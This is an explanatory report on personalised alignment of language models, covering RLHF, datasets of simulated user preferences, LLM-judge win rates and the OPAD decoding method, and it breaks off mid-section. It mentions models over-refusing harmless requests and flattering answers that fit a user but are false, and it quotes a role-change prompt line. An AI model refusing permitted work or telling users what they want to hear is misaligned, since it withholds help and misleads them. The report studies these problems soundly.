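# Personalised alignment of language models and its measurement by GPT-4 Turbo win rates

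## What it means to align a model to one user

Personalised alignment means adapting a language model's behaviour to one user's preferences, within limits that apply to everyone. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue a passage, and assistants such as ChatGPT run on one. Without further training, it follows complicated instructions badly and easily produces offensive or dangerous text, so developers train it on people's judgements of its answers. "Alignment" mostly refers to this further training, which usually aims to suit people in general.

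A response that suits people in general may suit a particular person poorly. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two users who ask about genetic editing. One wants clinical figures, technical detail and an account of what remains uncertain, while the other wants an everyday comparison and a simple explanation of the risks. A general-purpose assistant gives both the same cautious paragraph about promising research. Users' differences go beyond style. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) points out that the hundreds of millions of people who use these systems also differ in their values and politics, while a small number of developers and researchers typically set the norms.

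### Preference training

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) breaks into three steps. First, developers fine-tune the raw model on good examples of the work they want from it. Second, they have the model write pairs of answers to many prompts, ask people which answer in each pair they prefer, and use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score based on its prompt. Third, they train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving far from the version produced in the first step.

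The link between choices and numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the chance to about 73%, and a lead of three points to about 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula has no term for the person who made the choice, so a disagreement between two people looks the same as one person choosing inconsistently.

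### One reward for conflicting tastes

Suppose 60% of users want short answers, 40% want long ones, and each user always chooses accordingly. In the pooled data, the short answer wins 60% of the comparisons, so the best-fitting reward scores it higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. That gap would fit a user who mildly prefers short answers, but every user in this example has a firm preference for one length or the other.

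Now let the trained model give a short answer with probability p, whoever is asking. The share of users it satisfies is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), which is 60% at most, when every answer is short. A model that knew which user it was answering could satisfy all of them. (A medium-length answer is no way out here, because the example assumes that each group is content only with its own length. Real tastes are often softer, and then the loss is smaller.)

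Chakraborty and colleagues prove a general version of this. The fitted preference is an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by group size. The resulting loss to a group has a lower bound that rises as the group's tastes become more distinctive and falls as its share of the population grows. In their experiment on film reviews, the majority wanted positive sentiment and hardly cared about length, while the minority wanted concise text and was indifferent to sentiment. The trained model wrote very positive reviews and ignored conciseness. Since a review can be both positive and brief, a better way of combining the feedback could have served both groups with one model, which isn't possible in the 60/40 case.

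The pooled reward can serve users badly even on average, as Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) show in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They call the person whom the reward model describes a "mythical user", and they measure the loss from serving that person as the ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility that the trained model delivers. Part of the trouble is that a comparison records which answer someone prefers but carries little information about how strongly they prefer it. For RLHF, the worst-case ratio can grow exponentially with how sharply people's choices follow their utilities. This worst-case theorem doesn't estimate the loss in any deployed assistant, but it does mean that more comparisons of the same kind won't necessarily fix the problem.

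A model can suit its answers to a user better if it knows who is asking. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) observes that assistants with user accounts now have access to custom instructions, settings and persistent memory, so a single system can treat different users differently. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) expresses the goal mathematically by replacing the reward r(x, y), the value of answer y to prompt x, with r(x, y, u), its value to user u. The aim is then to find, for each user, the policy (the rule by which the model picks its answers) that makes this reward as high as possible on average. Often these policies are one model with different information about the user in its prompt.

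### The four requirements

To turn that formula into a working system, a developer has to learn what the user wants, represent it in a usable form, produce answers that fit it, and check that they do.

A system can learn a user's preferences from what the user states or from what it infers. Users state preferences directly, for example by complaining that an explanation was too theoretical. The system infers them from indirect signs such as past conversations, ratings, clicks, age or occupation. Guan and colleagues note that stated preferences are precise but scarce, because people are reluctant to give them, can't put them into words or don't know they have them. Stated preferences also aren't fully reliable. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) compares experts' explicit criteria with the scores they gave and finds that the criteria may miss part of what drives the scores.

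Inferring facts about users from their conversations introduces its own typical errors. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had a model extract lasting facts about users from their conversations, and human annotators checked the results. The share of doubtful or wrong extractions was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for the synthetic ones that researchers commonly use. In just over half of the uncertain cases, the model had generalised too far, for instance by concluding from one translation request that the user "is learning French". In others, it mistook details of a task for facts about the user, such as inferring five years of marketing experience from a fictional cover letter.

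The system then has to store what it has learned. It may keep a principle, a short written instruction such as "concise and to the point", or a persona, a description of the user from which someone still has to work out the preferences. Guan and colleagues also describe a numerical form. Each user gets a value between −1 and 1 on each of several dimensions, each answer gets a rating on the same dimensions, and the answer's score for that user is the sum of the products. For a user at −0.8 on length and +0.5 on technical detail, a long answer rated 0.9 and 0.6 scores −0.42, while a shorter one rated 0.2 and 0.4 scores +0.04. The shorter answer wins even though it has less of the detail this user likes. Most work of this type simplifies by holding the user's values fixed, but the same person may want a professional tone in a technical discussion and sympathy in a casual chat.

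To tailor an answer to a user, a model must choose which of the stored preferences are relevant to the question. Someone's job as a Java developer matters for a programming question but probably not for a recipe. When Zhang and colleagues asked people and five language models to make such choices, the models marked 20 to 40% more attributes as relevant than the people did. Methods for applying a preference range from adding a line to the prompt to changing the model's parameters, and some take too many resources to be practical. In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) consider it impractical to store a separate copy of a model for every user, or to gather enough data from each user to train one.

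To check whether a model is aligned to a user, Zhang and colleagues require its answer to be better than a generic one. This is stricter than looking for signs of the user's preference in the text, because mentioning a user's hobby can make an answer worse.

One user's feedback is usually too sparse to learn from, as Xie and colleagues explain, so systems borrow from users who seem similar. This is a reasonable way to make a first guess, but Wu and Bodhwani (2026) stress in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that matching a group doesn't imply suiting a person, or the reverse. They show how averages hide errors with an example of two equal-sized groups that favour option A with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A model that swaps the two probabilities still reproduces the overall 50/50 split. A group's average can hide errors about its individual members in the same way.

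Simulating people from descriptions may reduce these differences further. Zollo and colleagues prompted a reward model with 1,000 personas and found that one answer won a majority of the personas' votes on close to 90% of prompts. When they instead simulated users by mixing ten reward models in varying proportions, one answer won a majority on about half of prompts. The comparison shows that measured disagreement depends a good deal on how users are simulated, but it can't show how much real tastes vary because both populations are artificial.

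### Where taste ends

Guan and colleagues let personal preferences shape an answer only within the limits of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. For truth, *Evaluating LLM Personalization via Semantic Constraint Verification* (2026) classifies answers by whether they are correct and whether they fit the user. Only an answer that meets both conditions counts as personalisation. A correct answer that ignores the user's preferences is generic, and a false answer that fits them is sycophancy. Sycophancy matters most for measurement, because an evaluation that measures only fit would record it as a success.

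The boundary is clear enough for the dose of a medicine. It is less clear for another example from Guan and colleagues, the question of what happens after death. Their preferred answer is a biological account for one user and an assurance drawn from scripture for another, and they place both within bounds. Somebody has to decide where the outer limits lie, though, and Kirk and colleagues' complaint that a few developers set the norms for everyone applies to those limits as well as to style.

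### Judges and win rates

A large language model (LLM) judge is a model that researchers prompt to compare or score other models' answers. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), which uses such a judge, describes the method as scalable, internally consistent and inexpensive compared with human evaluation, but prone to favour whichever answer comes first.

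In a pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and sometimes can call a tie. In tests of personalisation, the pair is typically a generic answer and a personalised one, or the outputs of two rival methods. The judge's prompt also includes a principle or a persona. Careful experimenters shuffle the order of the answers.

The win rate is the share of these comparisons that one method wins against another. Without ties, 50% means that the two methods won equally often. With ties, the win rate depends on how one counts them. A method with 45 wins, 35 losses and 20 ties has a win rate of 45% if ties count as nothing, 55% if each counts as half a win, and 56% if they are left out. A high win rate may only mean that the other method was weak.

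A first-person judgement is made by the user whose preferences are in question. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, call such judgements the gold standard for personalisation, provided the users come from diverse backgrounds. They are slow and expensive to collect because nobody else can make them on the user's behalf.

A third-person judgement is made by someone else, or by a model, from a description. Applying a stated principle is easier than judging from a persona, which requires the judge to guess what the person would want. The persona may not include the relevant information. Dong and colleagues give the example of a doctor, whose profession reveals very little about their favourite drinks. Xie and colleagues therefore regard the verdicts of persona-prompted judges as simulations of user satisfaction.

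For some years, researchers often used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. OpenAI announced it on 6 November 2023 at its first developer conference (Crouse, 2023, *OpenAI DevDay*) and later set its shutdown for 23 October 2026 (OpenAI, *Deprecations*). It was a more capable successor to GPT-4. Its knowledge covered events up to April 2023, and its prompt could hold 128,000 tokens (fragments of words), or more than 300 pages. OpenAI charged one cent per thousand tokens of input and three cents per thousand of output, compared with three and six cents for the standard GPT-4. A thousand comparisons, each with a 2,000-token prompt and a 100-token verdict, therefore cost about $23 with GPT-4 Turbo and $66 with GPT-4.

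## How a user's preferences are written as principles

An experimenter needs a written statement of what a user wants in order to compare two answers on that user's behalf. The model that writes the answers receives this statement as an instruction, and the judge usually receives the same statement, or a paraphrase, as the standard for judging them. The statement can be a direct order, such as to talk like a poet, or something less direct, such as a handful of forum comments from which a model has to infer the user's tastes. Indirect statements are closer to what a real service knows about its users, but they require more guesswork.

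### Roles

The most explicit specification names a character for the model to play. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *Everyone Deserves A Reward* to build the Domain-Specific Preference (DSP) dataset. They wrote one role for each of four domains: academia ("an experienced researcher"), business ("a professional corporate manager"), entertainment ("a humorous and witty talk show host"), and literature and art ("a poet with infectious charm"). Each prompt adds a few lines about manner (the researcher speaks "rationally, logically, and rigorously") and three sample sentences.

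Cheng and colleagues then had ChatGPT answer 13,000 instructions from Alpaca, a public training set, in all four roles. Within each domain, the answer from that domain's role counts as preferred over the others. No person chose between the answers. Cheng and colleagues explain that collecting preferences from many different people would make the labelling far harder, so they used four scenarios to represent the preferences of four groups.

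A role describes a whole manner of speaking in one line. The four sets of answers are similar in length, averaging between 137 and 145 words, but differ in readability. On a standard score where higher means easier to read, the researcher's answers score 51, the manager's 53, the poet's 61 and the host's 65.

However, the automatic labels can be meaningless. One instruction asks for a story about a musician in under 40 words. In the researcher's story, the musician's "big break" comes when a record executive hears an acoustic set, and in the host's it comes when a song goes viral. The first isn't rigorous and the second isn't funny, yet the data include a preference between them. Cheng and colleagues trained a reward model on each domain, and it picked the host's answer in 88% of test pairs but the manager's in only 78%, which suggests that some roles affect the text less than others.

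A role also describes the speaker, not the listener. Someone who loves poetry may not want a poet to explain a tax return. An example from Cheng and colleagues suggests that a role fits an occasion better than it fits a person. In it, someone who asks for the most valuable films wants to hear about acting and cinematography at a film seminar, but about commercial value at a business event.

### Attributes in opposed pairs

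Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, split a user's wishes into three dimensions and wrote two opposed preferences for each.

| Dimension | Preference A | Preference B |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | "can be easily understood by an elementary school student" | "only a PhD Student in that specific field could understand" |
| Informativeness | "concise and to the point, without being verbose" | "very informative, without missing any background information" |
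| Style | "friendly, witty, funny, and humorous, like a close friend" | "in an unfriendly manner" |

Each preference completes a sentence that begins "Generate a response" when a model writes and "Choose a response" when it judges. A simulated user holds one preference from each row, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 users. The user ABA, for example, wants an answer that a child could follow, with all the background, in the tone of a close friend. For this user, the experimenter adds those three instructions to the question. When asked whether a banana is a fruit or a herb, one of Jang and colleagues' models gave ABA a chatty paragraph about bananas with yoghurt or honey. BBB, who wants expert, complete and unfriendly answers, got a dense sentence about the classification of the genus *Musa*.

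This format can represent conflict between users, as it was designed to, and can combine preferences that a single role would merge. But each preference is either on or off, so the format can't represent how much a user cares about it. ABA's first two preferences conflict, because some background is too hard for a child to understand, and the specification doesn't rank them.

Some preferences also don't suit the questions. Jang and colleagues tested on 50 prompts, after removing any wording that expressed a preference. One prompt asks what language people speak in Argentina, and it is hard to imagine a good answer that only a doctoral student could understand. The design also needed an opposite for "friendly", but it is not obvious who wants unfriendly answers. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the preferences in advance to measure methods, and that real people may hold other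 preferences and change their minds.

In a later experiment, Jang and colleagues added two more styles, "sassy" and "sarcastic", which raised the number of combinations to 2 × 2 × 4 = 16. *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests OPAD, a method that steers a model towards a principle as it generates text. The tests use the four DSP roles and eight single principles from Personalized Soups: the six in the table plus the sassy and sarcastic ones. Each of these eight principles asks for one thing, whereas each of Jang and colleagues' eight users wants three things at once. The single principles make an easier test because the model never has to reconcile two wishes.

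### Free-text system messages

In *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) propose that users state what they value in the system message, a standing instruction that comes before the user's request and governs how the model handles it. In principle, a user could write anything there, including preferences that the designers of a fixed list didn't think of.

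Training a model to follow such messages requires many examples, and Lee and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write nearly all of them. They first defined four broad dimensions (style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness), divided these into 18 narrower ones, and described 107 values by hand. For each of about 66,000 instructions, GPT-4 Turbo received a random selection of these values as an example and wrote three new sets to suit the instruction. It then turned each set into a system message, imitating examples drawn from 50 that the researchers had written, and wrote a matching answer. This produced almost 197,000 messages containing about 798,000 distinct values.

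One instruction is to write a Python function that reports which of two strings is longer. The accompanying message describes the model as "an adept Python mentor" whose audience "grasps basic programming concepts", and calls for several solutions. This is much more specific than a choice between a schoolchild and a doctoral student, because it sets the reader's level in programming itself. Some stated preferences can make no difference to the answer. The same message specifies teaching "rooted in a code of ethics", which can hardly affect a function that compares two lengths.

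The format has no common standard for judging responses, since every simulated user has a different text, and it depends on who writes that text. Lee and colleagues present the approach as letting users specify their values, but the values in the training data are limited to what GPT-4 Turbo could produce from the researchers' seeds. A human check of the test set removed 2.5% of its 945 items as substandard, which is evidence about the items' quality but doesn't establish that anyone holds the wishes in them.

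### Personas and histories

Most people never write a system message, so a system often has to infer the principle from a description of the user or from past behaviour. Ordinary preference data record which of two answers won but not why. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) start from a single such choice. They give a model the question and both answers, and ask it to describe, in one sentence, a user who would prefer a specified answer.

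In one example, someone asks whether brownies would be suitable for a school cake drive. The winning answer is a plain yes, while the losing answer adds that the brownies may need individual packaging. The model describes a user who would prefer the winning answer as someone who "values simplicity" and wants no additional details. It describes a user who would prefer the losing answer as practical and fond of "logistical considerations". A doctoral student rated 80 such personas and judged those for losing answers about as plausible as those for winning answers, but applicable to fewer people. The method can thus recover a minority's reasons for preferring an answer, which are lost when a single reward averages everyone's preferences.

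The model can't recover a person's actual reason for a choice. Someone might pick the short brownie answer because they like simplicity, or because they already have the packaging in the cupboard. Both reasons fit a single choice equally well, and the model writes down whichever seems more likely.

Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, apply inference on a much larger scale. Their dataset, AlignX, has 1.3 million examples, most from Reddit. It describes preferences on 90 dimensions, from personality traits and psychological needs to interests such as camping, and each preference is positive, negative or neutral. A persona can include comments, choices between pairs of comments, and a written description. In one example, a parent asks for advice about a ten-year-old with ADHD and learning difficulties who loves theatre. One reply is warm and recommends patience.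 The other recommends professional help instead of "miracles from strangers on the internet". For the persona, a young executive with "low agreeableness", the second, harsher reply counts as the right one.

Li and colleagues trained one version of their model to use an explicit principle. A separate model assigns the persona a value on each of the 90 dimensions, and fixed rules then turn the non-neutral values into a line of text such as "Low Agreeableness, Prefers direct communication to handle conflict". The answering model receives this line instead of the persona.

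There need not be any such executive, because the procedure that builds the examples runs backwards:

1. A model rates the replies to a post on every dimension, and an algorithm sorts them into groups with similar ratings.
2. The algorithm draws two replies from different groups at random and labels one of them as preferred.
3. A model receives both replies, with the question of who would like the first and dislike the second, and writes the description.
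4. A search through the other posts finds comments that resemble the preferred reply, and these become the user's history, whether or not one person wrote them all.

Li and colleagues call the personas "inferred proxies" rather than verified self-reports. Four human evaluators gave 500 of the persona descriptions an average of 8.8 out of 10 for qualities such as groundedness and consistency. They could compare a description with the text but could not ask the commenter whether it was true.

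The inferred forms also differ in how much they help. Li and colleagues measured how often a trained model favoured the preferred reply more strongly than a reference model did, where about 50% means that the persona was no help. Their best model reached 91% with written descriptions but only 58 to 60% with comments or choices. They conclude that behaviour is harder to interpret. Part of the gap may instead arise because the description comes from comparing the same two replies that the model must then tell apart. Balepur and colleagues noticed that their own personas, when inferred from the test answers, could leak hints about those answers, so they also tested with personas borrowed from the most similar question in the training data.

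### From following a principle to suiting a user

Zhu and colleagues give GPT-4 Turbo a question, two answers and a standard for choosing between them. For DSP, the standard is which answer "better aligns with the role", and for the Personalized Soups principles, it is which answer handles the request well in the target style. The model receives no information about a user. A win under the poet role means that GPT-4 Turbo judged the answer to be more like a poet's.

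That result applies to a user only if the user holds the principle, wants it applied to this question, and wants as much of it as the winning answer delivers. The DSP roles and the Personalized Soups attributes can't show whether these conditions are met, because researchers chose them and they don't record any real user's preferences. Jang and colleagues hired 24 crowdworkers, but their judgements don't show this either, since they judged on behalf of the eight simulated users rather than for themselves.

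There is a good case for using such tests to measure control. A model that rambles when told to be concise can't serve a person who wants concision, so following a principle is necessary even if it isn't enough. Testing opposed preferences also prevents a model from winning everywhere with one generally pleasing style. And because the principle is fixed and public, another laboratory can repeat the experiment, which is much harder with the shifting wishes of real people. On this reading, a high win rate means that the model is steerable. Whether users would steer it in those directions and like the results has to be tested separately.

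In a small study by Balepur and colleagues, ten computer science students wrote personas for 12 questions, on subjects such as party planning and job searches, and then rated two models' answers on a scale of 1 to 5. The model trained on inferred personas scored significantly higher on personalisation than the one trained on ordinary preference data, and both answered the questions about equally well. The students were judging the answers against principles they had written themselves. But each student wrote three different personas per question, and it is unlikely that all three described what the student actually wanted, so some of the ratings must have been closer to third-person judgements of an imagined user.

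### Persona sparsity

Even a true description of a real user may contain little or nothing that bears on a particular question, a problem called persona sparsity. Dong and colleagues give the example of the doctor's favourite drink. Even ten pages about a person's career may not reveal their taste in novels. Principles about style mostly avoid this problem, because almost any answer can be shorter or friendlier, but personas and histories are much more prone to it.

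A sparse profile limits how well any model can predict the user's preferences. Suppose a profile settles the user's preference on 30 questions out of 100, and on the other 70 the user is equally likely to prefer either answer. A model that reads the profile perfectly gets the 30 right and about half of the 70, or about 65 in total. A more capable model can't do better without learning more about the user. More history may help, but slowly. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose from about 54% with two examples of past behaviour to 59% with sixteen.

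The datasets largely exclude cases where the user's profile doesn't help. For Lee and colleagues' dataset, GPT-4 Turbo generated values to suit each instruction. Li and colleagues keep an example only if the persona and the preferred reply match in direction on at least one dimension. The students in Balepur and colleagues' study wrote their personas while looking at the question. These choices are sensible for training, since a model can't learn to use a profile from cases where the profile is no use. But the resulting scores apply only to cases where the profile helps, whereas a real assistant builds its profile before the user asks the next question.

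A model may make up a preference when the evidence is missing. Li and colleagues compared the preferences their system inferred with the correct ones. Only 36% of the preferences it marked as positive and 42% of those it marked as negative were correct. When the correct label was neutral, the system still assigned a preference about a third of the time. Replacing the inferred labels with the correct ones raised accuracy on full personas from 71% to 91%, so most of the errors came from inferring what the user wanted rather than from writing to suit it.

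A model may also force an irrelevant fact about the user into its answer. Balepur and colleagues asked their model to help a user who enjoys curry remember the word "venality", and it suggested "venom curry". When the persona was only that the user was a black man, the answer included "black snake charmers". Both answers use the persona, but neither is likely to help anyone remember that venality means openness to bribery.

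Balepur and colleagues suggest either training models on deliberately irrelevant personas so that they learn to abstain, or sending questions that need no persona to a model trained without personas. Both remedies depend on recognising which facts are irrelevant, but the models that Zhang and colleagues tested too readily treated a user's attributes as relevant.

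## How a model is made to follow a user's principle

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. To make the answer follow a principle, a developer can change the text the model reads, the parameters (the learned numbers that turn text into probabilities), or the probabilities themselves.

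### Prompting

Plain prompting adds the principle to the prompt alongside the question and changes nothing else. It needs no training or data, and it works even with a commercial model whose inner workings are hidden. It also barely slows the model. In *Linear Alignment*, Gao, Ge and colleagues (2024) measured Vicuna-7B, a small open model, at 46 tokens per second without a preference in the prompt and 45.8 with one.

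These advantages make prompting the most important baseline for any other method. If a complicated method beats a model that never received the principle, the result may show only that instructions help. To show that it does more than that, the method has to beat the same model with the principle in its prompt.

Models often follow a principle only in part. Zhu and colleagues asked a model for something that would cause a financial crisis and told it to act as a poet. The answer began, "A financial crisis can be caused by a variety of factors", and gave the collapse of a major financial institution as its example. With their method, OPAD, the answer began, "Oh, financial crisis, a tale of woe". This is much closer to a poet's manner, although its opening lines offer only "the pursuit of gold" as a cause. Following several principles at once is harder still. Jang and colleagues, whose simulated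 users each hold three preferences, conclude that prompting can combine them only to a limited extent.

Models differ greatly in how well they can adapt to a user. Gao and colleagues built a test of 536 items, each with a question, four descriptions of users and an answer written for each user. The model had to pick the answer that suited a given user. Mistral-7B, another small open model, was right 66% of the time, and their method raised this to 77%. GPT-4 reached 91% without the method. Switching to the stronger model therefore improved accuracy more than the method did, but GPT-4 had an advantage because it had generated most of the items. Picking a suitable answer may also be easier than writing one.

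### Personalized Soups

In 2023, Jang and colleagues built preferences into the parameters instead. Their base model was Tulu-7B, and for a preference such as "concise and to the point" the training ran as follows:

1. A larger model, Tulu-30B, wrote pairs of answers to 10,000 prompts, with the preference in its instructions.
2. GPT-4 chose the answer in each pair that fitted the preference better.
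3. Jang and colleagues trained a reward model on these choices. They added comparisons that ranked a fitting answer above a neutral one, and a neutral one above a negative one, because two fitting answers alone gave a less reliable reward.
4. Reinforcement learning then trained a copy of Tulu-7B to write answers that scored highly.

Six preferences gave six trained copies, or policies. To serve a user who wants simple, concise and friendly answers, the system takes the three matching policies and averages their parameters, number by number:

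merged model = w₁ × policy 1 + w₂ × policy 2 + w₃ × policy 3, where w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1

The result is a single model that no one has trained for this combination. Merging doesn't guarantee that it will be simple, concise and friendly, because a model's output doesn't depend linearly on its parameters. Jang and colleagues relied on earlier findings that merged models often keep the abilities of the models they combine. All the policies start from the same base model, so merging them with equal weights adds a third of each policy's changes to that base. Unequal weights could in principle represent a user who cares more about brevity than about tone.

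The main argument for merging is that it requires less training. Jang and colleagues compared it with Prompted-MORL (multi-objective reinforcement learning), which trains one policy on every combination of preferences, with the combination written in the prompt. With two options on each of k dimensions, Prompted-MORL has to cover 2ᵏ combinations, while merging needs only 2k policies, one for each preference. The difference is small for three dimensions (eight combinations against six policies) but large for ten (1,024 against 20). New preferences are also easier to add with merging. When Jang and colleagues introduced the sassy and sarcastic styles, they trained two more policies and left the other six alone, but they had to retrain Prompted-MORL on all 16 combinations.

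Every new preference needs its own data, reward model and round of reinforcement learning. A user who types an unusual principle into a settings page can't wait for this training. The policies also learn GPT-4's interpretation of each preference, because GPT-4 picked the winning answers in training. GPT-4 was also a judge in the evaluation.

### OPAD's rule for choosing a token

OPAD, published in 2025, changes the model's token probabilities as it generates text, without changing its parameters. Zhu and colleagues assume that the model already has the knowledge to answer and that it follows the principle only partly when prompted. If it lacks the knowledge, it needs training, and if it already follows the principle fully, OPAD can improve it little.

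For each new token, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the question, the principle and the answer so far. This gives each candidate token a probability, p_with.
2. Run the same model on the question and the answer so far, without the principle. This gives p_without.
3. Divide p_with by p_without. A ratio above 1 means that the principle made the token more likely.
4. Multiply p_with by the ratio raised to the power 1/β, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
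5. Choose a token, append it to the answer in both versions of the text, and start again.

In symbols:

p_new ∝ p_with × (p_with / p_without)^(1/β)

The smaller the number β, the more strongly the ratio counts. Suppose that the principle is to write in a poet's style, the answer so far ends in "the", and only two words can come next. The principle raises the probability of "moonlit" from 0.05 to 0.30 and lowers that of "bright" from 0.95 to 0.70. "Moonlit" is now six times as likely as before, but still less likely than "bright".

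At β = 2, the exponent is one half, so the rule uses the square root of each ratio. The score of "moonlit" is 0.30 × √6, or about 0.73, and the score of "bright" is 0.70 × √(0.70/0.95), or about 0.60. After rescaling, "moonlit" has a probability of 0.55.

| Next word | Without the principle | With the principle | OPAD, β = 2 | OPAD, β = 1 | OPAD, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| moonlit | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
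| bright | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.03 |

Zhu and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. With this method, plain prompting produces "bright", while OPAD produces "moonlit" for any β below about 2.5. Changing one token can change the rest of the answer, since each later token depends on those before it. When β is very large, the exponent approaches zero and the rule reduces to plain prompting. Zhu and colleagues used β = 2 for personal principles and β = 1 for general helpfulness, harmlessness and summarisation. When they lowered β to 0.5 on the DSP roles, OPAD lost more comparisons than it won.

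The rule comes from an optimisation problem much like the one in RLHF. Zhu and colleagues define the reward of a token as the logarithm of its ratio, r = ln(p_with / p_without), and look for the distribution p that maximises

average reward under p − β × KL(p ‖ p_with)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average, under p, of ln(p / p_with), and it is zero when p and p_with are the same. The first term pulls p towards tokens that the principle favours, and the second penalises p for moving away from the prompted model.

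To solve the problem, one sets the derivative with respect to each token's probability to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. This makes r − β × ln(p / p_with) the same for every token, so p must be proportional to p_with × exp(r/β). Because r is the logarithm of a ratio, exp(r/β) is that ratio raised to the power 1/β. In RLHF, the corresponding formula sums over every possible answer, and there are far too many answers to compute this. OPAD only has to sum over the vocabulary, because it solves the problem again each time it generates a token.

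In Zhu and colleagues' measurements on Vicuna, the two runs roughly double the time per token, from 0.037 to 0.073 seconds, but hardly change peak memory. Some of this delay looks avoidable, because Gao and colleagues' method also needs two runs per token but processes them in parallel as one batch and loses only about 8% of the speed. The computation still doubles, which matters to a busy service. OPAD also needs the probabilities of all candidate tokens, so a customer who receives only finished text from a model can't use it.

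### Whether the reward points towards the user

OPAD rewards tokens for being more likely with the principle than without it. Zhu and colleagues justify this with a proposition. They want to bring the prompted model as close as possible to the distribution of answers the user prefers, but they don't have that distribution, so they propose maximising the prompted model's divergence from the unprompted one as a surrogate. They give three conditions for this surrogate: the unprompted model is a poor match for the preferred answers, the principle fits those answers well, and the unprompted model gives at least some probability to everything the prompted model might write.

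The proof is a paragraph of informal reasoning, with no inequality that connects the two divergences. The claim fails in general because moving away from one distribution need not bring a model closer to another. Suppose the unprompted model gives "bright" a probability of 0.90, "moonlit" 0.09 and "xylophone" 0.01, and the user wants "moonlit". A model that always writes "moonlit" has a divergence of ln(1/0.09), or 2.4, from the unprompted one. A model that always writes "xylophone" has a divergence of ln(1/0.01), or 4.6, so the surrogate ranks it above the model that writes what the user wants.

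Zhu and colleagues could reply that their second condition rules this out, since no sensible principle leads to "xylophone". But if the principle already ensures that the prompted model is close to what the user wants, the divergence adds little. In practice, the penalty for leaving the prompted model keeps OPAD reasonable, and "xylophone" remains unlikely as long as its p_with is small enough.

*Contrastive Decoding* (2022), an older method, has a related difficulty. It favours text that a large model rates more highly than a small one does, but the small model is also right about much of grammar and common sense, so the method adds a constraint to keep the output plausible. OPAD's unprompted model is also right about many things. For example, it might give the correct name of a city a probability of 0.99 and a wrong name 0.01, and the poet principle might change these to 0.90 and 0.10.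 Greedy decoding would still pick the correct name with plain prompting, and with OPAD at β = 2, where the name's probability is 0.73. At β = 1 that probability falls to 0.45, and greedy decoding picks the wrong name. Zhu and colleagues describe OPAD as preserving the model's core knowledge, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

The ratio also strengthens every effect of the principle's wording, including unintended ones. The DSP prompt for the poet includes the sentence "Remember you are not an AI model anymore", and OPAD amplifies the effect of that sentence as well as the poetic style. Zhu and colleagues warn that strict adherence to a principle can produce formulaic or rigid text.

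OPAD can still work without the proposition. If a prompt moves the model in the right direction but not far enough, going further in that direction should help up to a point and harm beyond it. The results for different values of β fit this simpler account. But the account is an empirical claim about particular models and principles, so it has to be tested on each.

### The two-step reward

The procedure above leaves out one term of the paper's reward. Zhu and colleagues also add the previous token's log ratio to the current token's, reasoning that neighbouring tokens depend on each other. But the previous token is already fixed when the model chooses the current one, so its log ratio is the same for every candidate.

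In the example, suppose the previous word, "the", had a ratio of 2. At β = 2, this multiplies both candidates' scores by √2, raising "moonlit" from 0.73 to 1.04 and "bright" from 0.60 to 0.85. Rescaling brings them back to 0.55 and 0.45. The extra term cancels for any previous token and any β.

With greedy decoding, the one-step and two-step rewards should therefore produce identical answers. But Zhu and colleagues report that the two-step version beat plain prompting in 36% of comparisons with Vicuna and 38% with Mistral, while the one-step version did so in 30% with each model. A judge can give different verdicts on the same text, but that seems unlikely to account for gains of six and eight points.

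It seems more likely that the experiments used a slightly different calculation. The software might, for instance, add each candidate's ratio at the previous position to its ratio at the current one. The added ratios would differ between candidates, so they wouldn't cancel, and a word that the principle favoured one position earlier would get a second boost. The paper's notation arranges the probabilities in a table with a row for each position and a column for each vocabulary entry, which is compatible with this explanation but doesn't confirm it. Implementing the printed formula gives the one-step method, whichever version produced the reported results.

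### Self-contrastive decoding and Linear Alignment

Two methods from 2024 had already compared a model's output with and without an instruction. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, introduced self-contrastive decoding to make models less cautious. Some models refuse harmless questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. Shi and colleagues run the model with and without a prompt that stresses safety, treat the difference as the tendency to refuse, and subtract a multiple of it from the output. Zhu and colleagues reversed the sign to get a baseline that strengthens a principle:

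new score = with + α × (with − without)

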